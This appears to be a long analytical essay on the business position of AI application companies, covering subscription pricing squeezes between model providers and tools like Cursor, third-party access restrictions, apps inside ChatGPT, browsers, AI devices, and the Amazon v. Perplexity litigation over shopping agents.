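Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider charges $10 through its API for work that costs it $3 to run. The provider also sells its own coding tool for $200 a month. An application company rents the same model and charges the same monthly price. Each has three customers, who use the model lightly, moderately and heavily.

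| Customer's monthly use, at API prices | Cost to the provider | Provider's profit on a $200 plan | Application company's profit on a $200 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $15 | $185 | $150 |
| $300 | $90 | $110 | −$100 |
| $1,000 | $300 | −$100 | −$800 |
| All three: $1,350 | $405 | $195 | −$750 |

The provider loses money on its heaviest user but profits on the three together. The application company loses $750, and would still lose $75 if the provider gave it a 50% discount on the API. It could break even by charging each customer $450, but the light user would then pay nine times what their usage costs and would surely leave. It could instead cap each customer at $200 of use, but the heavy user would then get a fifth of what the provider offers for the same price.

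The real gap may be wider. In 2025, a $200 Claude Code subscription could use up to $2,000 of computing a month, according to a Cursor analysis reported by Forbes. A person who had seen other analyses later put the figure at about $5,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*. Cursor's own $200 plan includes $400 of use at API prices plus an unspecified bonus, according to Amplifying.

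These figures may be unreliable, because one comes from a competitor and the other from an unnamed source. Both also describe the most that a subscriber could use. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic pays to run its models, so the estimates probably value the computing at close to API prices. At the invented costs above, $5,000 of use would cost the provider $1,500, which would still be a heavy loss on one customer but much smaller than the headline number.

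The flat plan costs the provider more when computing power is scarce. In the example, the heavy user's work costs $300 to run, but the provider could have sold the same capacity to another customer for $1,000. A provider can afford to be generous to subscribers when it has idle machines, but if it is turning API customers away, it gives up a lot of revenue to win those subscribers. The Decoder expects prices to rise once people rely on AI in their daily work.

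One venture capitalist told Garfinkle that Anthropic was "trying to drown out Cursor", but competition with OpenAI could also explain the low prices. The two companies compete fiercely for programmers, and each would have to offer a cheap subscription to keep up with the other even if Cursor had never existed. Businesses also commonly charge flat fees for services that most customers use lightly, as gyms do. The effect on Cursor is the same either way. It resembles what Farrell and Katz called a price squeeze, except that the platform owner they describe wants the outside product to stay in use.

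Application companies would have trouble getting a court to stop this. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a company with no duty to supply its competitors doesn't break the law merely by setting its wholesale and retail prices too close together. EU law is more favourable, because it can forbid a dominant company to set those prices so close that an equally efficient competitor would lose money. But someone would first have to show that Anthropic or OpenAI dominates a market in which they compete with each other, Google and several makers of free models.

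Cursor passed some of the pressure on to its customers by raising its prices in 2026. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* that the increase was driving large companies to Claude Code. Others were leaving both products for open-source harnesses, programs that give a model tools and manage its work. These cut some companies' bills by as much as 97 percent, though that saving is not typical.

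### Who may use a Claude subscription

For a while, some toolmakers could avoid API prices. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let people log in with their Claude subscriptions, so its requests counted against the flat-rate plan. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar said that unauthorised tools caused faults that Anthropic could not diagnose and that users then blamed on Claude. Developers thought cost was the simpler explanation. They compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet where Claude Code limited how fast people ate and outside tools removed the limit.

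OpenCode quickly released a version that worked with ChatGPT subscriptions, with help from OpenAI, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). OpenAI had fewer coding customers to protect at the time, so it had more to gain from being open to outside tools. OpenAI might be less welcoming if Codex became the market leader.

On April 4 Anthropic made the ban official and applied it to tools such as OpenClaw, an agent that can work around the clock. People could still use Claude in these tools but had to pay separately (Axios, *The AI agent buffet is closed*, 2026). Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" (quoted in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*).

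Anthropic partly relented in May, announcing that from June 15 subscribers would get a monthly credit for outside tools, worth $20 on the cheapest plan and $100 or $200 on the larger ones. The credit pays for use at API prices and does not carry over to the next month. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, had to explain to confused customers that their Anthropic subscriptions would now have separate allowances for Anthropic's tools and for outside tools. OpenAI used the change to try to attract heavy users to Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

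The credit makes the price difference unusually clear. Someone who pays Anthropic $200 a month gets $200 of Claude in Zed, or up to $5,000 in Claude Code if the higher estimate is right. Anthropic's argument about cost has some merit, since an agent that runs around the clock can use far more than a person typing questions. But Claude Code is also an agent, and it can run for hours. Anthropic may be able to run it more cheaply than an outside tool, for example by having it reuse text the model has already processed. That could justify some difference in price, but surely not a factor of 25.

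### Apps inside ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI began letting other companies offer apps inside ChatGPT. The first included apps from Booking.com, Canva, Expedia, Spotify and Zillow, an American property site. That December OpenAI opened submissions to developers generally and added a directory of approved apps.

The system works much like Siri does with iPhone apps, except that the developer's code runs on a server instead of the phone. When a user asks ChatGPT for a flat in Seattle under $600,000 and has approved the connection to a property app, the model passes the area and the price to that app. The developer's server sends back the results with a small interface, such as a map, which ChatGPT shows in the conversation.

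People can call an app by name or choose it from a menu, but ChatGPT can also suggest one, and a small company would depend heavily on those suggestions. ChatGPT bases them on the conversation, the app's description and whether the user has already connected the app. This gives developers a reason to overstate their product's merits in the description. OpenAI's rules at the December launch prohibited descriptions that tried to make the model prefer one app to another. OpenAI also said it might feature apps that met higher standards of design and usefulness, which gives it discretion much like Apple's over the front page of the App Store.

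OpenAI also learns more about the customer than the app maker does. Someone looking for a flat may tell ChatGPT about a divorce, a new job and a child who needs a particular school, while the property site receives the area and the price range. OpenAI requires developers to collect only the data they need and not to try to reconstruct the conversation. These rules protect users' privacy, and they also mean that only OpenAI knows why the customer is moving.

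The December rules let apps sell physical goods but not subscriptions, credits or other digital products, so a design company could show its work in ChatGPT but not sell an upgrade there. For shopping, OpenAI had launched its own payment feature, Instant Checkout, in September 2025 and charged merchants a fee on each sale. In March 2026 it let merchants use their own checkouts instead, after finding its first version too inflexible.

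There is little public evidence of how much people use the apps. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but probably only a small fraction of them use the apps. To use one, a person has to want something that it does better than ChatGPT alone, notice it, and connect an account. ChatGPT's disappointing results inside Siri showed how many people such steps can lose. If the apps succeed, a property site that reaches people through ChatGPT on an iPhone will depend on two platform owners, OpenAI and Apple.

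### Are they only wrappers?

Critics call a product built on someone else's model a "wrapper", meaning a thin layer of software around that model. On this view, Cursor has no lasting advantage, because its competitors can rent the same model and the model's maker can offer the same product for less. Better models weaken its position further, because programmers need a good editor less when an agent writes the whole program than they did when the AI completed single lines of code. Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, accepted part of this argument when he told Garfinkle that the code editor "isn't the right form factor anymore".

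Cursor's revenue rose from $100 million a year at the start of 2025 to $4 billion by June 2026, mostly while Claude Code was on sale. This is strong evidence that customers found something in Cursor that they did not get from Claude alone, but weaker evidence that Cursor is a good business. One backer told Garfinkle that "burning $1 to make 90 cents isn't a business", and The Decoder reports that Cursor lost money on its subscriptions for individuals, though its plans for companies were profitable.

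An application company can also switch between model providers, whereas it has no alternative to Apple for reaching iPhone users. In May 2026 Anthropic's models did 57 percent of the coding work of several hundred engineers at Rippling, which makes personnel software, and OpenAI's did 16 percent. By the time The Information published *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*, OpenAI's models were doing more of the work than Anthropic's. When customers can move this quickly, a provider that raises its prices will lose business. But the engineers may have moved from Claude Code to Codex, in which case the switch would not have helped a company like Cursor, whose product makes it easy to change models. That feature is useful mainly to people who want to use several models.

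Some application companies have gone further and trained their own models. Cursor began doing this in 2025, and in January 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, called an urgent staff meeting to say that the company had to do much more of it. A team of about 20 researchers took open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and trained them further on Cursor's own data. One version of the resulting model, Composer, became the second most popular model in Cursor and cost much less to run than renting Claude. Cursor says that more than 85 percent of the work behind Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, was its own, and the rest came from Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model. It is not obvious how to measure such a share, and Cursor's own work on the model depended on having Kimi as a base.

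Open-weight models help even companies that never use them. Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that these models can hold down other models' prices without winning many customers. If an open-weight model can summarise a document for one cent and a provider's model does it slightly better for five, the provider can charge the extra four cents only to people who value the improvement that much. Buyers seem to care about cost. According to figures Willison quotes, companies that use the payment-card firm Ramp spent three and a half times as much on Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 in July 2026 as on its more expensive Fable 5. Open-weight models offer the least protection from high prices on tasks that only the best model can do, and those are the tasks for which a coding tool most needs Claude or GPT.

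Customers' data may be the most valuable thing an application company has. When a programmer accepts one suggestion from Cursor, rejects the next and rewrites a third, the company gets a record of what good work looks like, which is hard to collect any other way. Musk said that Grok had improved markedly after training on a large amount of Cursor's data. He had reason to praise the company because he was about to buy it, but SpaceX then paid $60 billion in stock for Cursor even though it already had models, engineers and computers, which suggests that it valued the data.

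Workflow, the way a product fits into a customer's daily routine, also offers protection, but it takes longer to build. A large company that has connected a tool to its private code, set rules for who may use it and trained 5,000 engineers will not replace it just because a competitor is $10 cheaper. Contracts with such companies are slower to win but tend to last. Cursor had customers in 67 percent of the Fortune 500 by March 2026, but many of them also pay for Claude Code and could gradually move their work there without cancelling Cursor.

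People did pay for Cursor, contrary to the wrapper argument, but the argument was largely right about how hard it would be for the company to stay independent. In March 2026 Truell told Garfinkle that he wanted to build a "long-lasting, independent, generational company". A month later he gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor, in a deal that also promised it computing power. Even a company with billions in revenue could not easily raise enough money to train good models while it was losing money on many of its users.

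Most application companies are in a different position from Cursor. A firm that sells scheduling software to dentists cannot train a model, but it may not need the best one, and it can change suppliers in a few days. Anthropic is also less likely to build software for dentists than for programmers, because its own staff and some of its biggest customers are programmers. If the firm's product is little more than a set of instructions to Claude, any competitor, not only Anthropic, could copy it in a weekend. A product that holds ten years of appointments and connects to insurers is harder to copy, and the model is one of the easier parts of it to replace.

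## Ways AI companies try to depend less on platform owners

A company that rents its model can often switch suppliers within days, but it can't choose which phones its customers use. The largest AI companies have tried to become popular enough that people seek them out, built browsers and devices, and given their assistants ways to operate other companies' software. Smaller companies have mostly had to spread their sales across several platforms.

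### Customers who look for the product

ChatGPT began in November 2022 as a website. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users about two months later, and OpenAI did not release an iPhone app until May 2023. Its earliest growth therefore owed nothing to an app store or a default. OpenAI has since reported these figures:

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 300 million |
| August 2025 | About 700 million |
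| February 2026 | More than 900 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |
| December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion |

The September figure appears in ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), and the other two 2026 figures appear in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. By December, more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, or about one user in twelve.

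OpenAI may be counting some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that OpenAI acknowledges duplicates from multiple accounts, devices and cookies in its research. OpenAI could count someone twice if they use ChatGPT without signing in at work and through an account at home. But even if a quarter of the total were duplicates, 900 million people would remain. The number of paying users is probably more reliable, since few people pay twice.

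OpenAI had planned for ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it was still just short in late July 2026 (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*). American media blamed stronger competition for the slow growth, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Some of that competition came from Gemini, which Google was paying Samsung to make available at the press of a button. But Gemini also improved, so we can't tell from ChatGPT's slower growth how much that placement helped Gemini.

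These figures show that an AI company can reach a mass audience without being a phone's default, but not that OpenAI can do without the phone makers. In June 2026 the data firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's phone app had a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*. Monthly and weekly figures are not directly comparable, but most ChatGPT users evidently use the app at least some of the time. They look for ChatGPT by name, but on an iPhone they find it in Apple's store, where Apple still collects its commission. Apple also reserves Siri's wake word for itself.

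Popularity gives ChatGPT some protection against removal, since Apple could lose iPhone customers by removing it. Apple runs no such risk by adding a good assistant of its own. Google Maps was extremely popular on the iPhone before Apple replaced it. Nearly all of ChatGPT's growth came while Siri was poor, and the rebuilt Siri reached iPhones only in September 2026. OpenAI reported about the same number of users in December as in late September, but the figures are so rounded that tens of millions of new users could be missing from them, and two months is too short to judge the new Siri's effect.

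Few companies can repeat what ChatGPT did, because it was so new and astonishing that newspapers gave it free publicity. Suppose a start-up pays $4 in advertising for each person who installs its app, and 4 percent of them subscribe, so each subscriber costs $100. If the company keeps $12 a month per subscriber after computing costs, it recovers that money in a little over eight months. If it sells through an app store that takes a 30 percent commission, it keeps only $6 and needs almost 17 months. It would probably also buy the advertising from Google, Meta or Apple.

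### Atlas, OpenAI's browser

In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser for the Mac with ChatGPT built in. In an ordinary browser ChatGPT is a page in one tab and can't see the other tabs, but in Atlas it could answer questions about whatever page was open. Paying users could also have it click and type on sites where they had already logged in. The maker of a browser also decides where searches typed into the address bar go, and Google pays Apple to receive those searches in Safari.

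One way for an AI company to depend less on platform owners is to own a browser. An OpenAI executive testified in April 2025 that the company would be interested in buying Chrome if a court made Google sell it. That August, Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for Chrome, far more than Perplexity itself was worth.

Building a browser is much cheaper. OpenAI built its Atlas browser from Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, so ordinary websites worked in it from the beginning. But Google does most of the work on Chromium and largely decides how it develops. A browser also gives a company little new freedom on the iPhone, because Apple still has to approve the app and, outside the EU and Japan, requires it to use Apple's software to display pages.

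Persuading people to switch browsers is harder. They have passwords and bookmarks saved in their current browser and are used to it. Microsoft has struggled to move people from Chrome to Edge even though Edge comes with Windows.

OpenAI closed its Atlas browser in August 2026, ten months after launching it. In March, Fidji Simo, who then ran OpenAI's applications business, had told staff that working on too many apps was slowing the company down. OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and the browser in one desktop program. It therefore closed Atlas more to avoid running separate products than because it had lost interest in browsing.

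People can use the combined program without giving up Chrome, which removes the biggest obstacle Atlas faced. But this also means OpenAI no longer controls the address bar. A user may stay inside OpenAI's program when asking ChatGPT to compare hotels, but typing "hotels in Lisbon" into Chrome still takes them to Google by default.

A small company can also build on Chromium. The Browser Company, a New York start-up, used it for Arc and then for Dia, a browser designed around an AI assistant. In September 2025 the company agreed to be bought for $610 million by Atlassian, which makes software for office teams. The sale was a good result for its investors, but it meant the company did not stay independent.

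### Operating other programs on a Mac

In August 2026, ChatGPT became able to control iMessage, Apple's messaging service, on the Mac. On an iPhone, an outside app can't read a person's iMessages and can send one only if the person confirms it. A Mac is more open because its owner can let one program read the screen and operate others. An assistant with those permissions can work in software whose maker never agreed to support it.

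Apple could tighten the permissions in any update, and it would have a good reason, since malware exploits them too. But it could not simply remove them, because people who are blind or can't use a mouse rely on programs that need these permissions, as do many businesses.

When an AI assistant works through iMessage on the customer's own Mac, Apple's servers presumably receive a message much like any other, so Apple has less to block. Apple had a much easier target in December 2023, when a small company called Beeper released an app that let Android users send iMessages by contacting Apple's servers directly. Apple blocked the app within days, and Beeper gave up after a few weeks of releasing fixes.

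Small companies can take this route because the Mac's owner grants the permissions, so they don't need to negotiate with Apple. But it doesn't help on phones, where most people use assistants.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An assistant that can operate a browser can shop at any online store without an agreement with the store's owner. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, however, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not authorised to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a distinctive user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon could have used that string to recognise and block Comet's assistant.

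On November 4, 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge barred the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused that order about a week later and cancelled it on August 4.

The appeals court's decision depended on how Perplexity's assistant, Comet, works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that when a user asks Comet to buy something on Amazon, Comet takes a screenshot of the Amazon page on the user's computer and sends it to Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as where to click, and the user's computer carries it out. Perplexity never communicates with Amazon's servers directly.

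To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without permission. The judges held that the user had accessed them, using the assistant as a tool. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that they also worried Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, among other things, that the assistant might not choose the best product or price for the customer.

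The reasoning is sensible for Comet, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on where an agent's browser runs. In an older case that Facebook won, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The judges said the result might differ for a more independent agent, or for one whose maker's servers contacted the website directly.

| How the agent reaches the store | Example | Position after the ruling |
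|---|---|---|
| Through a browser on the user's computer | Comet | A hacking claim against the AI company will probably fail |
| Through a browser on the AI company's servers | The agent OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 | Undecided, with more risk for the AI company |
| Through a connection the store has agreed to | An app inside ChatGPT | Permitted, on the store's terms |

An AI company therefore has a legal reason to run its agent on the customer's own device. That is difficult on iPhones, where an app can't operate another company's app or browser. Apple's limits may push a company to run the browser on its own servers, where its legal position is weaker.

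On September 10 the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban on Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, which said a ban "would impair consumer choice". But the judges were deciding only whether to stop Perplexity before a trial. They wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and they left open contract claims.

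Amazon soon used that opening. Earlier in September, Meta had released Muse, an agent that books restaurants, sends emails and shops. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20, after Meta refused to keep it out of Amazon's store. The next day, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon filed a new complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law and accused the company of misleading the appeals court. Amazon could also undermine the August decision if it can show that Comet communicates with the store differently from what the judges believed.

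Amazon's most persuasive complaint is that these agents don't identify themselves. A store that mistakes a program for a person will find it harder to detect fraud or work out who made a mistaken order. Perplexity's problem is equally real, because Amazon blocks agents that do identify themselves. Requiring agents to identify themselves would be fairer if the law also limited a large store's freedom to refuse them. In 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would create federal rules for agents used by consumers. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, gives the bill's full title, which includes the words "access", "gatekeeper" and "nondiscriminatory".

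Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is reasonable, but Amazon has not always followed this principle. Its "Buy for Me" feature buys products from other retailers' websites for people using Amazon's app. In January 2026, several small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out.

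Amazon also has advertising revenue to protect. It earned more than $56 billion from ads in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay to appear high in its search results, and an AI agent that goes straight to a product bypasses those ads. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reports that Amazon's own assistant has answered some searches in the store by default since May 2026. Scot Wingo, who advises retailers on AI shopping, said in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

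Kitson (2026), in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*, notes that people use agents mainly to research products and then buy for themselves, so the block should hardly affect Amazon's sales for now. It matters more to the AI companies, because an agent built to avoid needing Apple's permission may instead need permission from Amazon and every other large site.

The biggest companies may get that permission by agreement. Amazon has signalled that it is open to working with outside agents in future, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. Amazon is also a partner of OpenAI, and Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* speculates that Amazon could supply the checkout for purchases in ChatGPT. But the partnership has not yet given OpenAI open access. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's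 shopping AI agent* says that Amazon also plans to block OpenAI's and Google's shopping agents.

A ten-person start-up has little to offer Amazon in a negotiation and could hardly afford a year of federal litigation. It still benefits from Perplexity's victory, and it can send its agent to the many smaller shops that would welcome another customer from any source.

### A device of one's own

In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy io, a hardware start-up co-founded by Apple's former design chief, Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. OpenAI told a court in February 2026 that it would not ship its first device before the end of February 2027.

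With its own device, OpenAI would become a platform owner. It could choose the wake word, decide when the microphone listens and sell subscriptions without paying a commission. But its customers would still have their messages, photographs and contacts on their phones. A kitchen speaker can work without a phone, but a device worn outdoors needs a connection. If it connects through an iPhone, Apple decides how easily it pairs, which notifications it receives and whether its app may keep running in the background.

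Meta's glasses, which contain a camera, microphones and Meta AI, still depend on Apple and Google because people set them up with an app on an iPhone or Android phone. In December 2024 Apple said that Meta had made 15 requests for access to its technology under the DMA, more than any other company, and that some of the requests would expose users' private data. Meta is pursuing the strategy that Zuckerberg set out in his 2015 email. Its later losses from Apple's tracking rule made that strategy more urgent, but so far the glasses have given Meta a new reason to ask for Apple's help.

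Meta's smart glasses are still the most successful attempt to depend less on platform owners by selling a new device. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the glasses with Meta, said it had sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025, but Apple sells more than 200 million iPhones a year. Meta's Reality Labs, which also develops the glasses, lost about $19 billion in 2025. Almost no other company attempting this could survive a loss that large.

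Earlier attempts to escape the phone makers went worse:

| Product | What it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| HTC First, 2013 | An Android phone with Facebook on its home screen | AT&T cut the price from $99 to 99 cents within about a month |
| Amazon Fire Phone, 2014 | A phone with Amazon's version of Android | Amazon wrote off $170 million that autumn and stopped selling it in 2015 |
| Humane AI Pin, 2024 | A $699 badge with an AI assistant and its own mobile connection | HP bought most of the company's assets for $116 million; the pins stopped working in February 2025 |

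The HTC First offered too little that was new. Anyone who liked its home screen could install it on certain other Android phones, and many who tried it did not like it. Amazon controlled the Fire Phone's software but couldn't include Google's apps, so buyers had no Google Play, no official YouTube app and far fewer apps to choose from. Humane's pin was the most independent of the three, but it was slow, ran hot and often gave wrong answers.

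An AI device has one possible advantage over the Fire Phone. If its assistant can book a taxi or order food on the web, its maker doesn't need thousands of developers to write apps for it. But this works only if the companies that run those websites let the assistant use them. A device whose assistant can't shop at Amazon has a gap much like the Fire Phone's missing apps, so the dispute over Comet and Muse also affects what OpenAI could sell.

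### Apple's suit against OpenAI

In a July 2026 lawsuit, Apple accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets for this hardware work. Two of io's other founders, Tang Tan and Evans Hankey, had held senior design jobs at Apple. California generally doesn't let employers stop staff from joining a competitor, so Apple can't object to the hiring itself. It has to show that particular information was secret, that it took reasonable care to protect it, and that OpenAI improperly acquired, used or disclosed it. So far these are a competitor's unproven accusations.

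Such a case can hurt a company even without a verdict. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber over trade secrets in 2017. During the case a judge barred the engineer at its centre from working on the disputed sensors, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, though probably more because of a fatal crash and heavy losses than because of the lawsuit. In 2022 Apple sued Rivos, a chip start-up that had hired dozens of Apple engineers. They settled about two years later, and Rivos stayed in business.

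If a court restricted what OpenAI's engineers could work on, the device could be late, which would give Apple more time to improve Siri. The device may also make Apple less willing to help OpenAI while OpenAI still needs the iPhone. When OpenAI sold only an app, ChatGPT made the iPhone more useful. Now that OpenAI plans to sell hardware, it is closer to the challenger in Carlton and Waldman's theory, a company that the platform owner has reason to weaken early.

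### Several platforms and better contracts

Most AI companies can't build a phone, but many can sell through more than one channel. Anthropic offers Claude to businesses directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of these cloud providers demanded a larger share of sales, Anthropic could encourage customers to buy elsewhere. But a business that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud pays Amazon and may think of Amazon as its supplier.

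Economists call this multi-homing. Astropad and Duet both found new customers by supporting other systems, but doing so costs proportionally more for a small company. Suppose a start-up earns $1 million a year on the iPhone and sees a 10 percent chance each year that Apple will remove its app. An Android version would cost $200,000 a year and at first bring in only $150,000, a loss of $50,000 a year. But if Apple removed the iPhone app, the start-up would still have some income and a working product to show investors. The loss is like an insurance premium, and whether it is reasonable depends on how likely the start-up thinks removal is and how long it could survive without sales.

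A company that loses access to its iPhone customers needs another way to reach them, even if it is also on Android, because few people buy a new phone to keep an app. It can ask for an email address, sell subscriptions on its website and store people's work in an account that opens in any browser. These steps cost little and are probably the most useful ones a small company can take. OpenAI did something similar when it told ChatGPT users on WhatsApp to link their accounts before Meta's ban.

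A contract can also limit how suddenly a platform owner acts, but small companies rarely get to set the terms. Apple's standard developer agreement lets either side end it for any reason with 30 days' notice. Cursor got 11 weeks' notice from OpenAI, while Windsurf got less than five days from Anthropic. The same notice helps some companies more than others. Eleven weeks is plenty of time to replace one model with another, but three months was not enough for Luzia to rebuild an audience that had found it through WhatsApp.

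Even OpenAI could not get Apple to make it the only partner in Siri. Exclusivity can also restrict the AI company. For years, Microsoft was the only large cloud provider that could sell OpenAI's main models. OpenAI got money and computing power in return, but a business that bought everything through Amazon had a reason to choose Claude.

A small company's best chance of negotiating is with model providers, because several of them want its business and can offer nearly the same thing. A company that spends $2 million a year on a model may be able to get a fixed price for a year or a promise of 90 days' notice, but one that spends $2,000 will have to accept the provider's standard terms and should keep an API key from a second provider ready.
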